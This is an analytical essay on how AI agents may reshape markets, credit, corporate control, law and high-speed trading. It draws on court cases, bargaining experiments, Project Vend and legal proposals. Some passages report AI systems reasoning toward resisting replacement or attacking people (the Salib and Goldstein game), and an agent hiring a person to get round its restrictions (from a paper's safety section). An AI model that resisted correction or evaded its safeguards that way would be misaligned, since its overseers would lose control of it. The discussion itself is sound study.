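AI agents could form an open network like the web, in which any buyer's agent could contact any seller's. A small firm could then reach customers without paying a marketplace. The network would need shared standards, a way to find sellers, and a way to tell honest sellers from frauds.

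AI assistants could also develop as phone apps did. A few large companies would give assistants away and decide which sellers they deal with. These companies might keep out fraudsters and compensate customers for an assistant's mistakes, but they could charge sellers high fees for access.

Shahidi and colleagues make a related distinction between an agent that customers bring themselves and a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent works smoothly and can use the platform's data, but it may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. A customer's own agent can compare several platforms, but any of them can slow it down or block it.

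Amazon, which has its own shopping assistant, is in disputes with two companies over shopping agents. It sued one of them, the AI search company Perplexity, in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser that includes a shopping agent. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

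The case depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own machine and loads Amazon's pages as any browser would. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon's computers. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers.

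The judges also thought that the ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). However, the ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote that leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. He also asks whether Amazon could now take action against users, since the court has identified them as the ones visiting its site. Goldman thinks websites need some power to refuse visitors but will claim too much of it.

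Amazon soon turned to those terms. On 20 September it blocked Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. The next day, Amazon filed a revised complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

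Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The argument is reasonable for a restaurant, because a small business may not want an unknown company taking orders in its name, but it is less persuasive from the owner of a huge marketplace. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, offers a commercial reason for Amazon's position: it wants people to look at its pages, where it can sell advertising and suggest extra purchases.

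Apetrei's account of the main American sites in November shows no agreed policy:

| Company | Treatment of outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks both browsing and buying |
| eBay | Forbids orders without human review; allows some searching and browsing |
| Target | Allows browsing in some cases and blocks it in others |
| Shopify | Has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings to agents that buy |

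The dispute is still about whether agents may use shops built for people. People who shop without an agent lose nothing when Amazon blocks Muse. They could be harmed later if shops stopped maintaining their sites for people, or allowed only their own agents.

### When the other side has the better agent

Giving everyone an agent would not make them equal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from well below that cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models played both roles, over 50 products, with up to 30 rounds of offers.

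To put a price on the difference in skill, Zhu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 bargaining against itself as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model. They compared the 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal:

| Who had the weaker agent | Change in the price |
|---|---|
| Buyer | 1% to 2% higher |
| Seller | 7% to 14% lower |

The houses dominate these percentages, since the average payment was above $1.4 million. In the wider results, too, the seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points against a seller using GPT-3.5, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points against a buyer using GPT-3.5.

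A small business may therefore have more to lose than a shopper. A shopper who pays 2% more on $5,000 of purchases a year loses $100. A workshop with yearly sales of $200,000 that got 9.5% less, the average for the weaker sellers, would lose $19,000, which could be its whole profit. These losses arise only where the price is negotiable, but agents could make haggling worthwhile for many goods that now have a fixed price.

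Some of the models also disobeyed instructions. Qwen2.5-7B did worst, exceeding its budget in about 12% of cases, while the stronger models did so in less than 3%. Several weaker agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the retail price. These models are now very old, and a spending limit in ordinary code would keep any agent within its budget. But the limit would not make agents bargain harder. Those with generous budgets bargained less and got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than those with tight ones, so telling an agent the most you would pay can raise the price even if the agent never exceeds that figure.

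Better models still have an advantage in newer work. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) finds that, in bargaining over supply contracts, a model's capability determines how much of the possible gain the agents achieve and how reliably they avoid contracts that are worse than no deal.

Anthropic tested this in an office market for employees' real belongings. It ran four versions of the market, one whose deals the employees carried out and three for comparison. In two of the four, each employee had a 50% chance of being assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The employees didn't know about this.

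Those with Opus completed about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers, but only $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45, probably in part because the two groups of deals covered different items. The $2.45 is the better guide, but even it may be a little too high, because Anthropic could compare only deals that went through, and Opus may have picked better ones to pursue.

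Asking an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. An employee with a weak agent could not make up for its weakness by telling it to bargain harder.

The employees mostly failed to notice their disadvantage. They rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

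The survey is weaker evidence than the prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the survey could have missed a real preference. But the employees could see all four outcomes side by side, while an ordinary customer sees only one deal and can't know that a better agent would have saved $2.45.

How much this matters depends on what good agents cost. Shahidi and colleagues think providers may offer a slow free version and a better paid one, or charge for the computing an agent uses in a negotiation. A wealthy buyer could then spend more on computing to negotiate a house purchase than the seller can afford. They also point out that software is cheap to copy, which should keep prices down. If freely available models stay only months behind the best ones, most people could have a decent agent. Agents funded by advertising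 might also be free, but it would be unclear whether they served the user or the advertiser.

### Borrowing against a perfect record

A lender wants to know how likely a borrower is to repay and what it can recover if the borrower doesn't. An AI agent could offer a record of every payment it had made, which a computer could check in a moment. A person's record is full of gaps left by things like years abroad or bills paid in cash.

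The agent's repayment record is less reliable than it looks. Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base stayed within groups of linked wallets. An operator with such a group could lend itself the same $100 every week and build up a perfect repayment history. An operator can also give an agent a different model overnight and keep the old record, whereas a person's credit history still describes the same person. If the agent defaults, it has no wages or house for the lender to claim, and it can come back under a new name.

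A sensible lender would therefore lend to the person or company behind the agent, or demand collateral worth as much as the loan, in which case the agent's record would hardly matter. Agents that owned property in their own right would be more plausible borrowers, but the law would first have to let them own it and let lenders seize it if they defaulted.

People would then be competing for credit with other people and firms whose agents document everything. Take 1,000 borrowers, half of whom have a 2% chance of defaulting and half a 10% chance. A lender that can't tell them apart and recovers nothing from defaulters has to charge 6.4% to break even, leaving aside its other costs. Now 800 of them, equally divided between the two kinds, get complete digital records. The 400 reliable ones show theirs and pay 2.0%. The 400 risky ones keep quiet, so the lender can't distinguish them from the 200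 people who have no record to show:

| Borrower | Rate before records | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, with a record | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Risky, with a record | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Reliable, without a record | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| Risky, without a record | 6.4% | 9.5% |

A reliable person without a record now pays 50% more, although their income and habits have not changed. Anyone who values privacy must also choose between disclosing everything and looking like a bad risk.

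Small loans could also be hard to get without a complete digital record. If reviewing an application takes $40 worth of staff time, that is 0.4% of a $10,000 loan but 40% of a $100 one. Checking a digital record might cost a cent, so lenders could offer $100 for a week to a firm with a complete record and refuse to consider anyone else.

Agents could also widen access to credit. An immigrant with no local credit history may have paid rent on time for ten years in another country. An agent could collect the bank statements that show this, translate them and present them to twenty lenders in an afternoon. This would help only if the lenders accept such evidence and the foreign bank gives the agent access to the account.

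### What exclusion would look like

Today's restrictions mostly apply to AI agents, so an investigator in late 2026 would probably find few ordinary goods that a person couldn't buy without one. If that began to change, differences in price and speed would probably appear before outright refusals. Each of these signs has an innocent explanation that an investigator would have to rule out.

| What to compare | Possible sign of exclusion | Innocent explanation |
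|---|---|---|
| The same item, bought by hand and by an agent | People regularly pay more | Agents cost less to serve |
| Offers on the website and in the feed for agents | The cheapest appear only in the feed | The seller is trying out a new channel |
| Flats, tickets and other scarce things | They go before a person could complete the form | Demand is unusually high |
| Prices that small and large firms get for the same goods | Small firms fall further behind | Large firms offer better delivery or guarantees |
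| Loans to people who repay equally well | Those without digital records pay more | The loans differ in size or length |

The first comparison is the easiest to make. Two testers with similar accounts and the same delivery address could buy the same item at the same minute, one by hand and the other through an agent, then swap roles for the next purchase. A third tester should use a free agent. If the free agent gets the lower price too, people can avoid the higher price fairly easily. If only an expensive agent or the shop's own agent gets it, people who can't afford the expensive agent and don't trust the shop's have to pay more for the same item.

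## Who would hold the power to decide

A shopper whose agent always finds the lowest price still has no say in who owns the shops or what the law requires of them. People could keep their incomes and their access to markets and lose influence over the economy anyway. How much they lose depends on which decisions pass to AI systems. Four powers are easy to confuse here: approving a payment, setting an agent's budget and goals, controlling a company, and making the law. A supermarket chain that uses an agent to buy bread might divide them like this:

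| Power | Example | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a payment | Ordering 4,000 loaves from one bakery tonight | The agent |
| Setting the agent's budget and goals | Allowing $2 million a month and asking for local suppliers | The head of purchasing |
| Controlling the company | Replacing the head of purchasing, or selling the chain | Directors and shareholders |
| Making the law | Requiring allergy labels on every loaf | The legislature |

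Nobody at this chain approves orders any more, but people still run it, just as an owner can run a firm with 10,000 employees without approving most of its payments. Payment companies talk mostly about approval because that is the part they handle, but people lose little by giving it up if they keep the rest of the power to decide.

The other three powers can weaken even if the same people keep their job titles. The head of purchasing may ask the agent to propose its own budget, since it has better information about the bread market than she does, and then sign whatever it proposes. The directors may read only AI-written summaries. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still vote on every bill but rely on AI systems to tell them which bills to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means.

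A good test of whether a person has power over an AI agent is what happens when she refuses it. A head of purchasing has real power if she can halve the budget and the agent works within the smaller one. But if refusing would leave the shelves empty within a week, because only the agent knows how to buy bread, she probably won't refuse, even if her contract allows it.

### A shop run by an agent

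Project Vend is the best-known trial of a business run by an AI agent. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers. People restocked the shelves, supplied the money and wrote the agent's instructions, and they could end the trial at any time.

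The agent ran the shop badly. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15 online. In a later phase, with newer models, a second agent acted as chief executive and the shop agent had to follow fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, and the procedures seem to have helped more than the chief executive did.

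Those models are now old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what agents could do today. It is more interesting that the chief executive, itself an AI system, took over some of the power to set the shop agent's targets. But people had set the chief executive's own goals and still controlled the business.

As agents improve, firms will have to decide where people are still useful. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several reviewers handle a decision in turn, and each may correct a mistake or introduce one. The best order depends on a simple score:

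score = chance of correcting an error ÷ chance of introducing one

The reviewer with the highest score should go last. Someone who corrects 60% of errors and introduces an error 2% of the time scores 30 (60/2). Someone who corrects 80% but introduces an error 8% of the time scores 10 (80/8) and should go earlier, despite correcting more. Hadfield and Koh think people are likely to belong at the end of the chain for now, but nothing guarantees they will stay there. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough worked almost as well as the best possible arrangement. Fact-checking is a favourable case, though, because somebody can usually establish the right answer afterwards.

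### Whether careful firms lose

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people out of such decisions even if nobody wants that result. As AI systems get better at choosing investments and suppliers, a firm that insists on close human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and will have to delegate to AI too or lose its customers. Laws that governments made and could change add to this pressure, because employers must pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but not for software.

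The argument assumes that oversight costs a firm more than it saves. Suppose an agent drafts supply contracts for $10 each, and 2% of them contain a mistake that costs somebody $10,000. The average harm is then $200 a contract. A lawyer can find every such mistake for $50 a contract. Whether the careful firm loses depends on how much of the harm a careless firm has to pay for:

| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Cost per contract, unchecked | Cost per contract, checked |
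|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $60 |
| 10% | $30 | $60 |
| 25% | $60 | $60 |
| All | $210 | $60 |

If customers or strangers bear most of the harm, Kulveit and colleagues are right and the careless firm wins. Once the firm pays for more than a quarter of the harm, checking is cheaper and competition favours the careful firm. But if better agents cut the mistake rate to 0.2%, the average harm falls to $20 per contract, less than the $50 cost of checking, so even society as a whole would be better off if people stopped approving every contract.

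*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the AI economy on this problem. It argues that the cost of having AI do a task falls as computing grows, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time, which doesn't grow. If the lawyer in the example spends half an hour on each contract, checking 1,000 contracts a day takes 63 lawyers, and faster agents only add to the contracts waiting to be checked.

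Their formula for the cost of checking is

cost to verify = wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ experience

The middle term explains why AI spread first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. It may take years to tell whether a venture capital investment was good. An experienced investor can judge it sooner but charges more, and for some tasks the higher fee cancels out the benefit of a faster judgment.

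Automation may also reduce people's experience. In the model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice, and lose it at a steady rate. If AI takes half of the routine work and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much. The lawyer's check would then cost $100, and a firm would have to bear half of the harm, instead of a quarter, for checking to be worth the money. Catalini and colleagues cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their argument, but it doesn't show that anybody has become worse at checking.

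The obvious answer is to have AI check AI, but both systems may make the same mistakes. If a checker misses one in ten of the drafting agent's errors, the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. If it misses nine in ten because it tends to make the same mistakes, the rate falls only to 1.8%, even though the firm can truthfully report that it checked every contract.

Catalini and colleagues fear what they call a "hollow economy", in which recorded output soars but much of it fails to do what anybody wanted. They reply to Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* that people will be missed, because somebody has to direct the work, check it and answer for it.

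Part of that conclusion is true by definition. Once a check becomes something a machine can measure, such as a test that software must pass, their model reclassifies it from human verification to ordinary work that AI can do, so whatever verification remains must need people. The theory would be more informative if it estimated how much will remain, but it doesn't. It is still useful for predicting that the pressure will be worst in work that AI does cheaply and whose faults take years to appear.

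### Making every competitor check

A firm may be unable to afford oversight on its own that it could easily afford if its rivals had to pay for it too. Listed companies, for example, all pay for outside audits, so none loses business to the others by doing so. Governments could similarly require all firms to have a human decide on large loans or dismissals.

Courts can get a similar result without specifying who does the checking. If they make firms pay for the harm their agents cause, firms have a reason to find the cheapest check that works. Catalini and colleagues show that greater liability raises what a firm will spend on checking. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), presents liability rules as a way to stop reckless firms from outcompeting safe ones. Liability works badly when the harm costs more than the firm is worth,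 because a bankrupt company can't pay.

Shareholders can also insist on oversight, but they are the least reliable of these checks. They don't bear the harm a company does to outsiders, and most will accept less control in exchange for higher profits. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Millidge's point that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly. English landowners, for example, were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

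Kulveit and colleagues regard rules that require human oversight as stopgaps. The more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to evade it or lobby against it, and a country that keeps people in charge could fall behind one that doesn't.

The worry about falling behind deserves less weight, because a country with a large market can apply its rules to anything foreign firms sell there. Concerns about lobbying are harder to answer because they involve the power to make the law.

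### Whether governments would still need people

Kulveit and colleagues make a parallel argument about governments. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gave even unelected rulers some reason to educate and listen to them. South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools and the rule of law while they were still autocracies, and became democracies within about two generations. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens. Their rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

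AI profits could shape a government's incentives the way oil revenue does in oil-rich states. As workers' share of income falls and taxes on wages bring in less, the government has more to gain from supporting data centres than from improving schools.

Taxing people's spending wouldn't make the state depend on them for revenue again. If the state pays a woman $30,000 a year and collects $6,000 of it back when she shops, she depends on the state, which still spends a net $24,000 on her. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution solves the problem of income by making everything depend on the government's continued goodwill. People would be less exposed if they owned shares outright, although a government can tax or seize those as well.

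Force matters at least as much as money. Rulers know that police and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would have less reason to worry about such refusals or about revolt.

The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that democracy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners are better protected than a whole population without work would be, because they have working relatives and most workers expect to retire. The danger is probably greatest where courts and elections are already weak. Voters elsewhere have time to act, since wages are still a large share of income and governments still need the tax on them.

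### The law in 2026

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies qualify, but AI systems don't. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as property that has no rights or duties and can't be liable. When an AI agent buys bread for a supermarket, the supermarket is therefore the party to the contract.

Several US states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed laws that bar legal personhood for AI. These laws stop a court or an official from recognising an AI system as an owner, but they don't limit how many decisions a company can leave to software.

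It is less clear who is responsible when an agent does something nobody asked for. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a start-up with AI agents instead of people. One agent uses patent databases to design a product and may infringe somebody's rights. If an employee did this, both the employee and the employer could be liable. The agent can't be liable, and it is difficult to hold the founder responsible for what the agent did on its own.

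The law of agency covers people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using it as a list of problems to solve, such as how much authority an AI agent has and how to stop the agent from exceeding it, but advises against applying the law directly.

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since the mid-2010s that American company law already lets software run a company in all but name. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and can write most of its internal rules themselves:

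1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person leaves, and nobody takes their place.

A company can own assets and sign contracts while an AI program makes its decisions. A ban on AI personhood wouldn't prevent this, because the company is the legal person.

This arrangement would probably not survive a legal challenge. Under many state laws, an LLC that has had no members for a certain time must be wound up. Courts may also refuse to enforce the agreement behind it, and a bank will ask who controls the account. A legislature could also prohibit the arrangement by requiring every company to have a human member.

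That requirement wouldn't achieve much on its own. A member who stays on and signs whatever the program proposes gives it nearly as much control as it would have in Bayern's empty LLC, though the member can still change their mind. This arrangement seems a far more likely way for software to end up running companies, and it is much harder to detect because on paper the company looks like any other small business.

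### Registering agents

Proposals to change the law differ mainly in who would own things and who would pay when something goes wrong, such as when an AI agent agrees to supply timber it can't obtain and the buyer loses $1 million.

Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, which would be accountable for everything the agent does. A buyer would then know whom to sue. They compare this with the surnames, birth records and company registers that governments introduced as trade outgrew villages where everybody knew one another. A firm in the United States, for example, has to register with a state before it can use that state's courts.

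Courts rarely hold people responsible for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. The agent's owner might have told it only to "go make $1 million", and may have had no practical way to rule out a bad timber deal. Making the owner pay regardless would need new law. But it would make people more careful about which agents they use, which may be the best reason to do it.

Hadfield and Koh also consider treating agents more like companies. An agent could be sued in its own name, but only if it controlled assets that a court could seize. Suing an agent with $5,000 would be little use to a buyer who had lost $1 million, so somebody would have to decide how much each agent must hold. They also raise the possibility of licensing, with special training required for agents that work in fields such as law or finance.

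Registration doesn't change who holds any of the four powers. It doesn't help if the registered owner is a shell company with no money, or if the agent runs on a computer in a country that has no register.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, in order to protect people from those systems. The proposal is meant for future systems that can pursue long-term plans of their own and do most jobs better than people.

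Their argument starts from the fact that AI systems are property. If a system shares only 40% of its owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The system can't achieve its goals once it has been replaced, so it has reason to resist, and people then have reason to strike first. A simple game with invented scores shows the problem. The first number in each pair is the result for people, and the second is the result for the AI system:

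| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| People attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each scores better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 2 when they could have had 5. A treaty wouldn't help, because a breach might leave nobody to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would work, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems grew more powerful.

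Small trades can change the payoffs. An AI system might supply a cancer drug in return for computing time, and courts could enforce a deal of that size. If such trades are worth an extra 10 to each side as long as peace lasts, each side scores 15 from peace and still scores 8 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither gains by breaking the peace. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking.

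The argument also depends on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone less capable than you if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her taxes in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time.

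AI systems can copy themselves, so their scarce resource would be chips or energy instead of time. If chips are scarce, an AI system gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people don't run on chips. That reason to hire people no longer holds if energy is scarce, because people need energy to live and a more efficient AI system would gain more by using it itself. Salib and Goldstein say its incentive would then be to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

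That is a serious weakness, since data centres and people already draw on the same electricity. The proposal also conflicts with Korinek's finding that human incomes are safest when people keep all the property. Salib and Goldstein would give up that protection to reduce the risk of violence. Their plan would also be very hard to reverse, because it works only if AI systems trust people not to take the rights back.

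They would refuse AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights, and point out that foreign companies keep their property without having a vote. But companies influence the law without voting, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and a rich AI system could pay lobbyists too. Owning property could therefore give AI systems some power over the law.

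It is also unclear who would build such systems. A company that spends billions on an AI system expects to keep the system's earnings, and Episode 44 of the AXRP podcast (2025), an interview with Salib, discusses whether companies could profitably make AI systems that have rights. One advantage of the plan over present law is that a fine can deter an AI system that has something to lose.

### Agents that answer to no owner

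*The Agent Economy* goes furthest in giving power to AI agents, which would own assets outright. They would pay for their own computing from their earnings, without a bank or a court. Programs on a blockchain would hold each payment until the work was done. Groups of agents could also vote on how to run shared services, which would give them something close to control of a company.

The paper suggests three sources of compensation for the buyer who lost $1 million: a human sponsor, an insurer, or cryptocurrency that the agent has deposited in advance. It recommends relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually to insurance and deposits. It concedes that liable sponsors will keep their agents under tight control, which would defeat the purpose. A deposit avoids that problem but covers only the sum deposited. The paper also proposes letting agents borrow against their reputations, but a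 ruined reputation can't be used to repay anyone.

Blockchain programs can't settle most disputes. They can confirm that a calculation is correct, but not that a lorry delivered the right timber. The paper lists this as an unsolved problem.

In the most worrying example, which comes from the paper's own safety section, an agent whose built-in restrictions stop it from doing something harmful could pay a person to do it. The paper's remedies include barring some agents from hiring people, requiring several parties to approve large payments, and letting designated bodies freeze an agent's transactions. These are sensible precautions, but whoever can freeze an agent's money has the final say over what it does. If people hold that power, the agent is much less independent than the paper promises, but if other agents hold it, people have lost control over what the agent does as well as what it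 pays for.

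## Markets that run faster than people, and proposals to separate them

The power to freeze an AI agent's money is only useful if somebody can use it in time. Stock exchanges, the nearest existing case of a market that runs at machine speed, have had this problem for years because much of their trading happens in thousandths of a second or less. A famous accident in this kind of market was the flash crash of 2010.

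### Machines trade the shares, people own them

In high-frequency trading, computers complete trades within milliseconds or microseconds. Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016) put it at roughly 55% of American stock trading. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* gives a 2025 figure of close to 45% for high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers. (Market makers offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference between the two prices.) The two figures cover different groups of firms, so they don't show a decline. American law doesn't define high-frequency trading, and estimates depend heavily on the method of counting. In a sample of 100 European stocks from May 2013, its share of trading ranged from 24% to 43% depending on the method, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

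Investors have mostly gained from algorithmic trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that it had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, including how easily people can find someone to trade with. The report also cited studies in which some kinds of algorithmic trading made bad trading days worse.

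People who quote prices for a living, known as market makers, have done less well. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. In May 2010 each contract was worth about $50,000, and its price moved in steps of $12.50. If good news arrives while a person is offering to sell at the old price, a faster trader can buy the contract before the person withdraws the offer and gain $12.50. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found trading that fits this description. When high-frequency traders bought more than they sold in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for 20 seconds. A market maker who loses $12.50 hundreds of times a day will go out of business, though a saver who trades once a year would hardly notice the loss.

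People still own most shares, directly or through funds. MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* (2025) reports that 58% of American households hold stock, and that individual investors account for an estimated 30% to 37% of daily share trading. High-frequency firms own very little, because they sell almost everything soon after they buy it. In the E-mini market, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, or about $300 million. High-frequency firms account for so much trading partly because the same share can pass through several of them on its way from one saver to another.

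### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The joint report by the two regulators responsible, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length, gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it held. It gave the job to a program that aimed to make up 9% of the trading volume of the previous minute. The program took no account of price or time.
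2. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries and ordinary investors bought the first contracts. So did arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. They sold the matching shares at the same time, which carried the selling pressure into the stock market.
3. By 2:45, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and prices were falling fast.
4. At 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds.
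5. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.
6. Many individual shares and funds kept falling because they had run out of buyers too. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Many of these orders came from ordinary customers.
7. By 3:08, the E-mini had almost regained its earlier price.

The regulators took nearly five months to explain the 36-minute event, publishing their full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

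The 9% rule was dangerous because trading volume can rise without any new buyers who want to keep the contracts. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If nervous traders then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, the program sells 3,600.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept trading in the same way when prices fell in the 2010 Flash Crash, while slower market makers changed how they traded. The fast traders therefore didn't cause the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour. But they could hold only a few thousand contracts in total, and their speed didn't raise that limit.

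Tomašev and colleagues cite the crash as a case of trading algorithms triggering a collapse. That is fair but incomplete, because a person chose to sell $4.1 billion of futures that afternoon, and somebody set up the selling program without a price limit. Researchers also disagree about how aggressively the program sold. The data company Nanex argues that it always waited for buyers, while a later study of the program's orders found that about half traded at whatever price was available.

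### Trading halts and batch auctions

During the five-second halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any of them out. It then held an auction, as it does every morning, to find a single price at which to restart trading. Within weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with stock exchanges on a similar pause for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

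The five-second halt in E-mini trading seems to have helped mainly by letting offers to buy build up before the next sale. Halts are often described as giving people time to think, but five seconds is hardly enough for that, so many of the orders that helped the E-mini recover probably came from software.

A batch auction applies the same idea all day. Instead of matching each order on arrival, the exchange collects orders for a short period, say 100 milliseconds, and then trades them all at one price. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $100.00 when news makes it worth $100.10. A fast trader can react in 1 millisecond and the market maker in 2. In continuous trading, the fast trader always buys at $100.00 before the market maker can withdraw the offer. With batches, the market maker can withdraw it in time unless the news arrives in the last 2 milliseconds. If the news arrives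 in the final millisecond, the fast trader is too late as well, so speed decides the result for only 1 millisecond in every 100.

Even then, if several fast traders want the share, they have to outbid one another, so most of the 10 cents goes to the market maker.

European exchanges already use frequent batch auctions. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous trading on open exchanges declined between 2022 and 2025, while these auctions and other methods grew. The consultancy iason says the regulator's data show that the auctions' market share doubled, which has raised questions about their transparency.

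Batching orders every 100 milliseconds puts fast and slightly slower computers on equal terms, but it doesn't help a person who needs ten seconds to read a price. An auction also can't produce buyers when nobody wants to buy.

### What carries over to AI agents

The E-mini was easy to stop because it trades on only one exchange. An AI agent that buys data or rents a van deals directly with the seller, so no exchange can halt trading. The closest equivalent in x402 is the facilitator. Three facilitators handle most of the activity, so they could stop most payments if they acted together. That concentration creates other risks, but it would be useful in an emergency.

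Exchanges also cancelled some of the worst trades of 6 May afterwards, which isn't possible with a standard x402 payment.

Most of what agents buy is less prone to a price crash than shares are. People sell shares when the price is falling and they expect it to fall further, but they don't return goods such as boots for that reason. A crash is more plausible in computing time, which comes in fairly standard units and which agents could buy to resell.

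Given the same careless instruction, a language model might notice that prices had become absurd and ask its principal what to do, whereas the fund's program had no way to notice. But thousands of agents that run on the same model might all reach the same wrong conclusion in the same second. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) recommends that regulators make financial firms map which data, models and infrastructure they depend on. It also recommends reviewing trading halts and traders' required deposits with AI-driven crashes in mind.

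Simple limits inside each trading firm would also help. A supervisory briefing from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, covers the checks that firms run on orders before sending them, and touches on the use of AI. One such check is a minimum price, which would have stopped the 2010 program from selling once the price fell below it.

### When only one side understands the other

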